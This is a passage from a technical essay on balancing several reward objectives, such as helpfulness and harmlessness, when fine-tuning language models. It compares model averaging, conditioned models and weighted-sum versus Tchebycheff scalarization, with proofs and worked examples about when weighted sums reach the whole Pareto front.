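Rame and colleagues claim that two training runs were enough to match the front from a full sweep. They trained LLaMA-7B to summarize text with PPO, using one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They scored each front by hypervolume, which here is the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news articles, the averaged models scored 0.367 and the sweep 0.340, a small but clear advantage for the sweep. On Reddit posts, the averaged models scored 1.176 and the sweep 1.186, practically a tie.

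Jiang and colleagues got a very different result on Reddit posts. Averaging reached a hypervolume of 0.75 (higher is better), compared with 3.76 for the sweep over even weights. Both sets had the same two end models, so the whole difference comes from the four models in between. The gaps between neighboring averaged models had a coefficient of variation of 1.69. The maximum for five gaps is 2, when one gap spans the entire length, so the averaged models must have clustered on either side of one large gap.

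The setups differ in several ways at once:

| | Rame and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaMA-7B, tuned to follow instructions | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct |
| Start of the single-reward runs | The instruction-tuned model | A policy trained on equal weights for 10 epochs |
| Epochs on Reddit posts | 1 | 12 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000141 | 0.00005 |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 |
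| KL coefficient | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A higher learning rate and more epochs probably moved the small model's parameters further apart, which makes averaging riskier. Rame and colleagues doubled their training time on news articles and still got good results, but doubling is a mild test. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the small model and limited training budget contributed to the problem. The way they averaged may also have contributed. Their type of adapter stores each change to the network as a product of two small matrices, and averaging the matrices separately is not the same as averaging the products.

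A third test makes it unlikely that averaging generally fails on Reddit posts. When Xie and colleagues averaged 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models in eleven proportions, none of the resulting models dominated another, and they were fairly evenly spaced. No experiment has varied model size alone, so a developer with a small model should train at least one policy on the weighted sum and check whether the averaged models come close to that policy.

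Averaging also works less well when the rewards conflict. In image captioning, Rame and colleagues found that the sweep did better than averaging when one of the two rewards was an outlier that hurt the other measures. They acknowledge that fully opposed rewards are likely to give worse results, which is a serious limitation when the rewards are for helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Training better endpoints

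Bone Soup, a method from Xie and colleagues, also averages models, but it trains each one on a mixture dominated by one reward, for example with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. In the two-parameter example, this gives models at (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71), whose midpoint is (2, −0.58). The weighted sum of rewards at the midpoint differs from the optimum by less than 0.001.

The averaging coefficients depend on the reward mixtures used to train the models. A user who wants weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gets the first model. For weights of 1 and 0, the coefficients are 3 and −2, which extrapolate well beyond both models. In the example, this gives the point (1, 0.06), where the first reward is −0.87, while the model trained on that reward alone reaches 0. Bone Soup therefore works best near the middle of the front. Training on mixtures with a dominant weight of 0.8 would reduce the extrapolation, with coefficients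 of 1.33 and −0.33 for the same user weights.

To choose the dominant weight, Xie and colleagues try 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a fifth of the training steps each and keep the weight that gives the highest hypervolume. The table shows the hypervolumes.

| Rewards | Rewarded Soups | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Helpful and humorous | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Faithful and preferred summaries | 0.61 | 1.12 |
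| Factual and relevant answers | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Complete and relevant answers | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Factual and complete answers | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Part of Bone Soup's advantage may come instead from its last step, which moves the averaged model further from the starting model by a factor tuned on validation data. This step improved its front on helpfulness and harmlessness. It resembles lowering β, which could have helped ordinary averaging too.

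Both methods also had higher hypervolumes than a full sweep on the three pairs of rewards for long answers. But the sweep had only two or three undominated policies per pair, compared with nine to eleven for the averaged models, and a set with so few points has a low hypervolume even if each point is excellent. Xie and colleagues report that with all three rewards together, the sweep's front dominated the front from ordinary averaging, and Bone Soup's front dominated the sweep's.

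### Giving the weights to the model as input

A conditioned model takes the desired trade-off as an input along with the prompt, so one network can cover all trade-offs. In Rewards-in-Context, developers label training responses with their reward scores and fine-tune the model to write each response given its prompt and scores. A user can later ask for, say, high helpfulness and moderate humor. SteerLM and Directional Preference Alignment work similarly, while *Panacea* (2024) feeds the preference weights into the network's parameters instead of the prompt.

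The model has to learn what small differences between numbers mean, which is difficult. Xie and colleagues tested Rewards-in-Context with eleven requested weightings. On helpfulness and harmlessness, its hypervolume was 0.45, less than half that of ordinary averaging, and eight of the eleven results were undominated. On Reddit summaries, it had the highest hypervolume of any method, 1.23, but only six results were undominated. A single number for the whole front would hide how often users didn't get a useful response to a change in the weights.

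The next table compares how much compute the methods need, counting each short Bone Soup trial as a fifth of a run. It includes multi-objective decoding, which combines the outputs of single-reward models while they generate text.

| Method | Training runs for 2, 3 and 4 rewards | Models running at once |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep with steps of 0.1 | 11, 66, 286 | 1 |
| Rewarded Soups | 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
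| Bone Soup | 3.2, 4.8, 6.4 | 1 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Conditioned model | 1 | 1 |

The runs need different amounts of compute, since a conditioned model has to learn every trade-off in its single run. A developer who needs only one final model can combine the approaches by using averaged models to find roughly which trade-off people prefer, then training two or three policies on weighted sums near it.

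## Which trade-offs can no weighted sum reach?

A finer sweep of the weights usually finds more policies, but it may leave gaps in the Pareto front that no weights could fill. A point on the front is supported if it maximizes the weighted sum for at least one set of weights, and unsupported otherwise. *ParetoChat* (2026), which traces the weighted-sum method to a 1963 paper by Zadeh, warns that the method can miss points when the attainable set is non-convex or consists of separate points. Whether a front has unsupported points depends only on the shape of the attainable set, so we can ignore the KL penalty and the training algorithm for now.

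### Positive weights always give a Pareto-optimal point

Suppose every weight is positive and a reward vector $v$ has the highest weighted sum in the attainable set. If another attainable vector $u$ dominated $v$, it would be at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. Its weighted sum would then be higher than $v$'s, which is impossible. So no attainable vector dominates $v$, whatever the shape of the set.

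The proof fails if a weight is zero. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one option scores (0.8, 0.7) and another (0.8, 0.2). If the first reward has all the weight, the two options tie, although the first option dominates the second. The second option is only weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other option scores higher on every reward.

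Geoffrion's *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization* (a 1967 RAND memorandum, published as a journal article in 1968) proves the stronger result that positive weights limit how much one reward can gain for each point another loses. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2. Moving from the point with the highest weighted sum to any other attainable point then gains at most 4 points of harmlessness for each point of helpfulness lost, because a larger gain would raise the sum. Geoffrion calls a Pareto-optimal point properly efficient if the gain per point lost has a limit of this kind. With $n$ rewards, he shows that $n-1$ times the largest ratio between two weights is a valid limit.

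Some Pareto-optimal points have no such ceiling. On the quarter circle around the origin, moving from (1, 0) to (0.995, 0.1) gains 20 times as much harmlessness as it loses in helpfulness, and this ratio grows without limit as the move gets shorter. The point (1, 0) is Pareto optimal, but it has the highest weighted sum only if harmlessness has a weight of zero.

### On a convex set, every Pareto-optimal point has weights

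The converse needs an assumption about the shape of the attainable set. Suppose the set is convex, and let $v$ be a Pareto-optimal vector in it. Adding every vector that some attainable vector matches or beats on all rewards fills in the space below the set and keeps it convex. No vector in the filled-in set is higher than $v$ on every reward, so $v$ lies on its boundary.

The supporting hyperplane theorem now applies. It states that through any boundary point of a convex set we can draw a flat surface (a straight line if there are two rewards) that has the whole set on one side. In symbols, there are numbers $w_i$, not all zero, such that

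$$\sum_i w_i u_i \le \sum_i w_i v_i \quad \text{for every } u \text{ in the filled-in set}$$

None of these numbers can be negative. If $w_1$ were negative, lowering the first reward of $v$ would raise the sum. But the lowered vector also belongs to the filled-in set, so its sum cannot be higher than that of $v$. Dividing the numbers by their total gives non-negative weights that add up to 1, and $v$ has the highest weighted sum under them.

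The proof uses only the convexity of the filled-in set, and *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states the condition the same way. For example, a crescent whose outer edge faces the top right is not convex, but filling in the space below it removes the hollow. A dent in the original set can therefore violate the condition only if it is on the side where the front lies.

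Geoffrion's version of the converse assumes that the options form a convex set and that every objective is a concave function of them. A point is then properly efficient exactly when it maximizes a weighted sum with strictly positive weights. Because the objectives are concave, a blend of two options scores at least as high on every objective as the average of their scores, so the filled-in set is convex. Geoffrion adds that if the objectives are also continuous and the set of options is closed, any Pareto-optimal point that isn't properly efficient is a limit of points that are. On the quarter circle, for example, positive weights on harmlessness that shrink towards zero give points that approach (1, 0).

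*Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2025) trains one neural network to edit others so that they meet requirements such as fairness or a smaller size. The paper notes that solutions of a weighted sum are Pareto optimal, as in the first theorem, but takes the second for granted by assuming that each Pareto-optimal solution can be reached with some weight. One of its objectives counts the connections left in a network. Since this count is always a whole number, the attainable points may not form a convex set, although training uses a continuous approximation.

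### Why no weights select C

In the running example, A scores (1, 0), B scores (0, 1) and C scores (0.45, 0.45). Suppose the developer has to choose one of the three outright. C is Pareto optimal, because A is less harmless and B is less helpful. Let $w$ be the weight on helpfulness and $1-w$ the weight on harmlessness. The weighted sums are

$$A: \; w \qquad B: \; 1-w \qquad C: \; 0.45w + 0.45(1-w) = 0.45$$

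C scores 0.45 under every choice of weights. The larger of $w$ and $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so A or B always beats C. Losing C can be serious, because it is the only acceptable response if the developer needs at least 0.4 on both rewards.

The average of A and B is (0.5, 0.5), which is better than C on both rewards. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017) gives the general rule that weighted sums miss any point that a weighted average of other points dominates. The average's weighted sum lies between those of A and B, so if it exceeds C's, at least one of A and B must do so too. The average does not have to be available for this to happen. (A policy that chose between A and B at random would achieve it, but here only outright choices count.)

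If C were further out, at (0.6, 0.6), it would have the highest weighted sum for every $w$ from 0.4 to 0.6. At (0.52, 0.52), that range would shrink to 0.48 to 0.52. At (0.5, 0.5), C would only tie with the other two, at $w = 0.5$.

Where the Pareto front curves inward, a weighted sum can miss far more than one point. For example, the curve $\sqrt{r_1}+\sqrt{r_2}=1$ runs from (0, 1) through (0.25, 0.25) to (1, 0). Every point on it is Pareto optimal if nothing above it is attainable. But a weighted sum always has its maximum at one of the two ends, so a sweep over a thousand weights would return only those two points.

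### A moving line

With two rewards, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a line with slope $-w_1/w_2$. Raising the sum slides the line towards the top right without turning it. The attainable points with the highest weighted sum are the last ones the line touches.

If the front bulges outward, a line with the right slope can touch any point on it last. If the front has a dent, the line always passes the points in the dent before it reaches a point on one side or the other. With equal weights in the running example, the line reaches C when the two rewards add up to 0.9, and A and B when they add up to 1. Tilting the line can make A or B the last point it touches, but never C.

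Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, gave a geometrical argument for why weighted sums reach every part of a front only if it is convex, a fact they described as already well known. They also used the slope of the front to explain why evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced points, even on convex fronts. The weights set the slope of the line, so the spacing of the points depends on how quickly the slope of the front changes. At a sharp corner, many weights select the same point, as when C is at (0.6, 0.6). Where the front is nearly straight, a tiny range of weights covers a long stretch.

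### Flat stretches

A straight stretch of the front is the borderline case. Suppose the front is the line segment from A to B. At $w = 0.5$ every point on it has the same weighted sum, as the mixtures of A and B did without a KL penalty. At 0.51 only A maximizes the sum, and at 0.49 only B does, so a change of 0.02 in the weight moves both rewards across their whole range.

The convexity theorem still holds, because every point on the segment is optimal for some weight vector. But the theorem guarantees only that each point is one of the optimal solutions, and an algorithm that returns a single solution may return any of them. Qiu and colleagues point out that a developer would have to find all the solutions at that one weight vector to recover the front.

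*Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) therefore separates supported points that are corners of the front from those that are not. Bachtler (2026), in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, proves that a point that isn't a corner is optimal only for weights at which all the corners it averages are also optimal. A is optimal for weights from 0.5 to 1 and B for weights from 0 to 0.5, so the points between them are optimal only at 0.5.

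Papers also define "supported" differently, as Bachtler warns. Bachtler allows zero weights, while *The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2019) requires every weight to be positive. The quarter circle's endpoint (1, 0) is therefore supported only under Bachtler's definition.

A slight bulge makes every point reachable in principle but hardly helps in practice. Take the front

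$$r_2 = 1 - r_1 + 0.04\,r_1(1-r_1)$$

whose middle, at (0.5, 0.51), is only 0.01 above the straight line. Its slope varies from −0.96 at one end to −1.04 at the other, so all the points between the ends correspond to weights between 0.49 and 0.51. A sweep in steps of 0.1 would find the two ends and the middle and nothing else.

### Tchebycheff scalarization

Replacing the sum with a different formula can reach into a dent. Tchebycheff scalarization starts from an ideal vector $z$, whose entry $z_i$ is the highest attainable value of reward $i$ plus a small margin. It then chooses the attainable vector that minimizes the largest weighted shortfall:

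$$\min_{v}\; \max_i\; w_i\,(z_i - v_i)$$

In the running example, the ideal vector is (1, 1), ignoring the margin. With equal weights, A has no shortfall in helpfulness and a weighted shortfall of 0.5 in harmlessness, so its largest weighted shortfall is 0.5. B's is also 0.5. C falls short by 0.55 on each reward, or 0.275 after weighting, so C wins because its largest weighted shortfall is the lowest. The table compares this method with the weighted sum, under which the highest sum wins.

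| Weight on helpfulness | Sum, A | Sum, B | Sum, C | Shortfall, A | Shortfall, B | Shortfall, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.385 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.385 |

C wins for every weight between about 0.355 and 0.645.

The method can select any Pareto-optimal vector $v$, whatever the shape of the set. It selects $v$ when each weight is proportional to $1/(z_i - v_i)$, which the margin keeps finite. These weights make all the weighted shortfalls of $v$ equal, so another vector could have a lower maximum only if it were higher than $v$ on every reward. No attainable vector is, because $v$ is Pareto optimal. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) credits Choo and Atkins (1983) with the full theorem, that a solution is weakly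 Pareto optimal if and only if some weights make it a Tchebycheff solution.

Geometrically, a right-angled corner replaces the moving line. Vectors whose shortfalls all stay below a given limit lie above and to the right of the corner, and lowering the limit moves the corner towards the ideal point. The corner fits into hollows that a straight line would skip.

The method can also select individual points on a flat stretch. On the segment from A to B, a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness selects (0.6, 0.4), and a weight of 0.61 selects (0.61, 0.39). Qiu and colleagues prefer the method partly for this reason. But the weights no longer express an exchange rate. Doubling the weight on harmlessness relative to helpfulness halves the target ratio of the harmlessness shortfall to the helpfulness shortfall, however much helpfulness is lost.

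### What the Tchebycheff method costs

The developer first has to estimate the ideal vector, which lists the highest value each reward can reach on its own. An error in this estimate can change the result. If the developer believed that helpfulness could reach 2 instead of 1, the largest shortfalls at equal weights would be 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0.775 for C, so A would win. C would still be reachable, for example at a weight of 0.26 on helpfulness, but equal weights would no longer give a balanced response.

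The maximum also has a kink wherever two weighted shortfalls are equal, and the best solution often lies exactly there. The gradient improves only helpfulness on one side of the kink and only harmlessness on the other, so training can zigzag across it. Lin and colleagues give the standard worst-case figures for convex problems, where getting within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps for a function with kinks and $1/\varepsilon$ for a smooth one. Ignoring constant factors, an error of 0.01 would take 10,000 steps with kinks and 100 without.

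Finally, the winner may be only weakly Pareto optimal. For example, C dominates a response D that scores (0.45, 0.3). But at a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness, the two tie, because the largest weighted shortfall for each is 0.33, in helpfulness, and D's lower harmlessness doesn't affect it. A unique solution is Pareto optimal, but a developer may have no practical way to check for ties.

### Smoothing the maximum

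Lin and colleagues remove the kink by minimizing

$$\mu \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left(\frac{w_i\,(z_i - v_i)}{\mu}\right)$$

where μ controls the amount of smoothing. This is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most $\mu \log n$, or 0.07 for two rewards at μ = 0.1. Every shortfall now affects the result, so with positive weights a dominated response always scores worse than one that dominates it. At μ = 0.1, C gets 0.359 and D gets 0.377, which breaks the tie. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, use the smooth version to approximate non-convex fronts in a simulated city that has to share out its resources. *Few for Many* (2024) extends it to choosing several solutions together, with a guarantee that each is at least weakly Pareto optimal.

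Too much smoothing brings back the original problem. As μ grows, the formula ranks options more and more like the weighted sum. With equal weights in the running example, lower values are better:

| μ | A and B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.501 | 0.344 | C |
| 1 | 0.974 | 0.968 | C |
| 2 | 1.652 | 1.661 | A and B |

A developer therefore has to make μ small compared with the differences in weighted shortfall, even though a small μ sharpens the bend and makes training harder.

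The constraint method sets a limit instead of a weight, and it needs neither μ nor the ideal vector. If the developer asks for the most helpful response with a harmlessness of at least 0.4, the method selects C.

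## Does that limit apply to language models?

A weighted sum could not select C because the developer had to choose a single response. A language model gives every response a probability and samples from them, which changes the results it can achieve. Much of the disagreement about weighted sums and language models comes from this difference.

Lu, Wang and colleagues, who proposed using hypervolume or gradients to change the weights during training, state that fixed weights provably miss non-convex parts of the Pareto front. They consider this especially serious for language models, because average rewards depend on a network's parameters in a highly non-linear way. In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) prove that a weighted sum can recover a language model's entire front. Both groups rely on the supporting hyperplane theorem, so they agree about convex sets but disagree about whether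 a language model's attainable set is one.

The set of reward vectors can be convex even when rewards depend non-linearly on the parameters. Take a policy with one parameter θ that answers A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and B otherwise. Each average reward is an S-shaped function of θ, neither convex nor concave, yet the reward vectors $(p, 1-p)$ form a straight line between A's reward vector and B's. The theorem depends only on the set of reward vectors, although the non-linearity can make good policies harder to find.

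### Tossing a coin between two policies

Suppose a new policy tosses a biased coin before each response. With probability α it answers as policy $\pi_a$ would, and otherwise as $\pi_b$ would. An average reward is a sum of scores multiplied by probabilities, so for every reward

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}[r_i] = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_a}[r_i] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[r_i]$$

Every point on the line between two attainable reward vectors is therefore attainable too, so the set is convex. In the running example, choosing between A and B with a fair coin gives an average reward of (0.5, 0.5), which is higher than C's (0.45, 0.45) on both rewards. C is no longer Pareto optimal, so a weighted sum doesn't miss a point on the Pareto front by skipping it.

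The policy has to toss the coin once per response, not once per word. Suppose $\pi_a$ always writes "Sure, here" and $\pi_b$ always writes "Sorry, no". Averaging their next-word probabilities at each step would produce "Sure, no" and "Sorry, here" a quarter of the time each. A single language model can still reproduce the exact mixture if it uses a weighted average, where each policy's weight is proportional to α (for $\pi_a$) or 1 − α (for $\pi_b$) times the probability that the policy would have written the text so far. After "Sure", all the weight is on $\pi_a$, because $\pi_b$ never starts with that word.

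The argument also works for tasks with many steps, such as long conversations. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes each policy by its occupancy measure, which is how often the policy takes each action in each situation, counting later steps less. With finitely many situations and actions, these measures form a convex set, and the expected total reward is linear in them.

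### Adding the KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the score on each reward is $J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The divergence is convex in the policy, so the divergence of a mixture of two policies is at most the average of their divergences. The mixture therefore scores at least their average score on every reward.

In the running example at β = 0.1, a policy that always answers A has a divergence of log 3 and scores (0.89, −0.11), and one that always answers B scores (−0.11, 0.89). The average of these vectors is (0.39, 0.39), but a policy that chooses between A and B by coin toss scores (0.46, 0.46) because it stays closer to the reference policy.

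For any two attainable vectors, some attainable vector is at least as high as their average in every component, even if the average is not attainable. The attainable set together with everything below it is therefore convex, which is enough for the theorem to apply. If the weights add up to 1, the weighted sum of the penalized scores equals the usual training objective, so every policy on the penalized front is the best one for some choice of weights.

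The result applies to the penalized scores, and a plot of the raw rewards can look different. At β = 0.1 in the running example, training on one reward alone gives average rewards of about (0.998, 0.002) or the reverse, and training with equal weights gives (0.488, 0.488). The equal-weight policy lies slightly below the straight line between the other two, so the plotted curve dips there. But its divergence from the reference policy is only 0.02, compared with 1.07 for each of the others. If the developer instead compared all policies within the same divergence limit, their raw reward vectors would form a convex set, because a mixture of two policies within the limit is also within it.

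### What the proofs assume

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove convexity for an agent that acts forever, with finitely many states and actions and discounted later rewards. The policy may choose actions at random, but their probabilities can depend only on the current state. The paper rejects the older belief that such policies give non-convex sets, and names surveys by Roijers and colleagues (2013) and Hayes and colleagues (2022) among the works that held it. Lu, Wang and colleagues cite the same two surveys to support their own claim that fixed weights fail.

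A small example in the 2023 paper shows how both views can seem right. An agent moves between two states, each with two possible actions. Starting from the first state, its four deterministic policies have the following expected totals:

| Action in first state | Action in second state | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 6.5 | 8 |
| First | Second | 4 | 8.5 |
| Second | First | 12.5 | 2 |
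| Second | Second | 10 | 2.5 |

None of the four deterministic policies dominates another, yet no weights select the last one. An agent that takes the first action 5/12 of the time in the first state and always in the second earns (10, 4.5), which dominates the last policy. A developer who considered only deterministic policies would therefore wrongly conclude that weighted sums miss part of the front.

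The example also shows why many algorithms find few policies in practice. A weight on the first reward below 1/6 selects (4, 8.5), a weight between 1/6 and 1/2 selects (6.5, 8), and a higher weight selects (12.5, 2). The randomized policies between these corners are optimal only at weights of exactly 1/6 or 1/2, where they tie with the corners. Lu, Herman and Yu remove the ties by adding a strongly concave function of the action probabilities to every reward. Language-model training usually already subtracts the KL divergence, which has the same effect.

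Qiu and colleagues prove a stronger result for tasks of fixed length. With randomized policies, the attainable set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Strictly positive weights then reach every Pareto-optimal policy, so none of them needs a zero weight, as the end of the quarter circle did. For deterministic policies, the weights may reach only some of the front. (A summary in the paper's introduction credits deterministic policies with full coverage, which appears to be a slip.)

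Weights are still hard to use on these flat sides, as they were on the straight stretches in the previous section. The KL penalty curves the sides, but only slightly when β is small.

Jiang and colleagues, who developed SURF, show that with the KL penalty each weight vector has exactly one best policy and that sweeping the weights reaches the whole front. Their proof rewrites the penalized problem in terms of occupancy measures, which makes it convex. Policies and occupancy measures must correspond one-to-one, so the policy must reach every state with at least some minimum probability. In a language model, a state is a prompt plus the text so far, so that minimum would be extremely small. They also treat the policy as a table of probabilities that training can set freely, which a network's parameters do not allow.

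*Panacea* is the only one of these papers to state its theorem for a language model's response distribution. The method trains one model for all trade-offs by inserting the user's weights into small adapter matrices in every layer, with new random weights for each training batch. The theorem assumes that, for every weight vector, the model can reach the highest possible weighted sum and can represent every probability distribution over responses. No network of fixed size can represent every distribution over long texts, and these adapters have only eight shared components plus one per reward, although Zhong and colleagues call both assumptions easy to satisfy.

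The proof also contains an error that doesn't affect the conclusion about reward models. According to its central lemma, a mixture of two policies scores exactly the average of their scores, even with the KL penalty. The mixture can score higher, as the coin toss above shows, but the proof only needs it to score at least the average. The lemma also covers direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. There, a coin toss between the policies can score below the average, but the conclusion still holds because a normalized geometric mean of the two always scores at least the average.

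### When the model always gives the same answer

Developers often turn off randomness when they deploy a model. Under greedy decoding, the model always writes the most probable next token, so each prompt gets one fixed response. There are good reasons to avoid randomness. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the example of choosing medical treatments, where it may be hard to explain to practitioners why the choice was partly random.

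If the policy is deterministic, C is again Pareto optimal on a single prompt, and no weights select it. But training averages rewards over many prompts, and a deterministic policy can answer A on some and B on others. On two copies of the running example, answering A on one and B on the other gives average rewards of (0.5, 0.5).

The Shapley–Folkman lemma, which the economist Ross Starr published in 1969, generalizes this. Suppose there are $m$ equally common prompts and $n$ rewards, and the policy can choose its response to each prompt separately. Then a policy that randomizes on at most $n$ prompts can reach any combination of average rewards that a policy randomizing on every prompt can. With two rewards and 1,000 prompts, the policy needs to randomize on at most two prompts.

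Starr's version of the result bounds the error from removing the remaining randomness. If each prompt's reward vectors fit inside a ball of radius $R$, every average that randomization can reach lies within

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,R}{m}$$

of an average that fixed responses can reach. For rewards between 0 and 1, $R$ is at most $\sqrt{n}/2$, so the bound is $n/(2m)$. That is 0.001 for two rewards and 1,000 prompts, and 0.0025 for five rewards.

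The dents are even smaller in the running example. If every prompt offers the same A, B and C, the only unsupported points on the front come from policies that answer C on exactly one prompt. The two average rewards of such a policy add up to 0.9 with one prompt, 0.99 with ten and 0.9999 with a thousand, compared with 1 for policies that use only A and B.

If all prompts were identical, the front would be flat and weights would be hard to use. Varied prompts give the weights more control. Suppose that on each prompt A scores $(h, 0)$, B scores $(0, 1-h)$ and C scores $(0.45h, 0.45(1-h))$, and that $h$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. With a weight of $w$ on helpfulness, the weighted sum is highest for A where $h$ exceeds $1-w$ and for B elsewhere.

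| Weight on helpfulness | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.255 | 0.455 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.7 | 0.455 | 0.255 |

The averages change smoothly with the weight, although every response is fixed. Developers often want this, since a model should answer a question about algebra and refuse one about building a bomb. The weighted sum still doesn't select C on any prompt.

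### When the network is too limited

All these arguments assume that a policy can mix other policies or treat each prompt separately. If a network can do neither, its front may have a dent. In the earlier example, suppose "Sure, here" scores (1, 0), "Sorry, no" scores (0, 1), and the two nonsensical combinations score (0, 0). If a model's choice of second word cannot depend on its first, and it writes "Sure" with probability $p$ and "here" with probability $q$, its average scores are $pq$ and $(1-p)(1-q)$.

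The best such models have $p = q$, which puts them on the curve $\sqrt{r_1}+\sqrt{r_2}=1$. This is the inward-curving front from the previous section, where maximizing a weighted sum gives only the two ends. The balanced model averages (0.25, 0.25) because half of its answers are nonsense. A model with one word of memory can reach (0.5, 0.5).

Real language models take everything they have written so far as input, so they don't have this limit. But exactly reproducing a mixture of two networks may take a network large enough to contain both, and fine-tuning with small adapters further restricts which models training can produce. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023), from which Zhong and colleagues adapted their lemma, reached the opposite conclusion for linear models too small to fit every task. It found that weighted sums generally cannot reach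 every point on these models' front, especially in the balanced part. This result doesn't show how large the dents in the front are for a model with billions of parameters.

A developer can avoid the capacity problem by keeping two finished models and choosing between them at random for each request. The developer can then attain any mixture of the two models' reward vectors, regardless of what the networks can represent, but must store both models.

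### When training stops short

A convex front guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find the best policy for them. In the two-word example, if helpfulness has a weight of 0.4, the best policy always writes "Sorry, no" and totals 0.6. Suppose the limited model starts with "Sure" and "here" each at 90%. Raising the probability of "Sure" changes the weighted sum at a rate of $q - 0.6$, where $q$ is the probability of "here". This rate is positive, and the same applies to raising the probability of "here", so training pushes both to 100% and stops at a total of 0.4.

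In *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) aim for Pareto stationarity, a weaker property than Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto stationary if, judging by the gradients, no small change to its parameters improves every reward at once. The model stuck at "Sure, here" shows that a stationary policy can be the wrong one for its reward weights.

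An experiment with *Panacea* suggests that training a separate policy for each set of weights can also miss better trade-offs. Zhong and colleagues trained 11 policies this way, using different weights for helpfulness and harmlessness, but a single model conditioned on the weights had a better Pareto front. They suggest that learning one trade-off helped the model learn the others. However, the plot shows rewards without the KL penalty, so the result could also be explained by differences in how far the models moved from the reference model.

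### Families of merged models

Averaging the parameters of two models differs from tossing a coin to choose between them, so the set of rewards attainable by merging need not be convex. In the simplest case, where the parameters are the log-probabilities of A, B and C, averaging the helpfulness and harmlessness models at β = 0.1 gives the same policy as training on equal weights, with rewards of (0.488, 0.488). Tossing a coin to choose between the two models gives average rewards of almost exactly (0.5, 0.5).

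A dent matters less here because the developer sets the averaging coefficients directly and can pick any merged model, including one in a dent. The developer would miss the models in a dent only by choosing among the merged models according to a weighted sum of their scores.

### When the best of several responses counts

Mixing two policies averages their rewards only if users see a single sampled response. Some systems use best-of-$N$, which draws $N$ responses and returns the one that scores highest. The expected score of the returned response is then not linear in the policy.

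Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* that the best-of-$N$ score is concave, meaning that a mixture of two policies scores at least the average of their scores. Suppose a model gives two responses, and one user wants the more helpful one while another wants the more harmless one. If each response is a coin toss between a helpful response A and a harmless response B, at least one is A three quarters of the time, and at least one is B equally often. The mixture therefore scores (0.75, 0.75), while the average of always giving A and always giving B is (0.5, 0.5). Because the score is concave, the convexity argument still holds, and weighted sums of these best-of-$N$ scores reach the whole front.

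The best policy for such a sum can differ greatly from the best policy for ordinary averages. In one example, a response is a number $y$ between 0 and 1, and the two rewards are $1-y^2$ and $1-(1-y)^2$. With equal weights and no KL penalty, ordinary training produces a policy that always returns 0.5, which scores 0.75 on both rewards. With best-of-2, the optimal policy spreads its responses evenly from 0 to 1, and the selected response averages 0.83 on whichever reward the user cares about.

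Takakura and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with rewards for answers near 50 and 150 tokens long. Ordinary GRPO produced only medium-length answers, which suited neither preference. Training on the best-of-$N$ scores produced both short and long answers. In a test on helpfulness and harmlessness with $N = 4$, their method improved the front when users received the best of four responses, but ordinary training did better when users received a single response.

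Concavity fails for some other selection rules. Takakura and colleagues name soft best-of-$N$, which favors high-scoring responses without always choosing the highest, and worst-of-$N$. Worst-of-$N$ matters for safety because a malicious user can repeat a request until the model complies. If each reward counts only the worse of two responses, the coin toss between A and B scores (0.25, 0.25), while always answering C still scores (0.45, 0.45). C is Pareto optimal again, even among randomized policies, but no weights select it. With equal weights, for example, always answering A or always answering B totals 0.5, while C totals 0.45.

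### Balanced averages and balanced answers

The coin toss has better average rewards than C, but half of its answers are useless and the other half are harmful. A user who wants every answer to be reasonably helpful and reasonably safe will therefore prefer C. The convexity proofs don't cover this preference because they use only each policy's average rewards.

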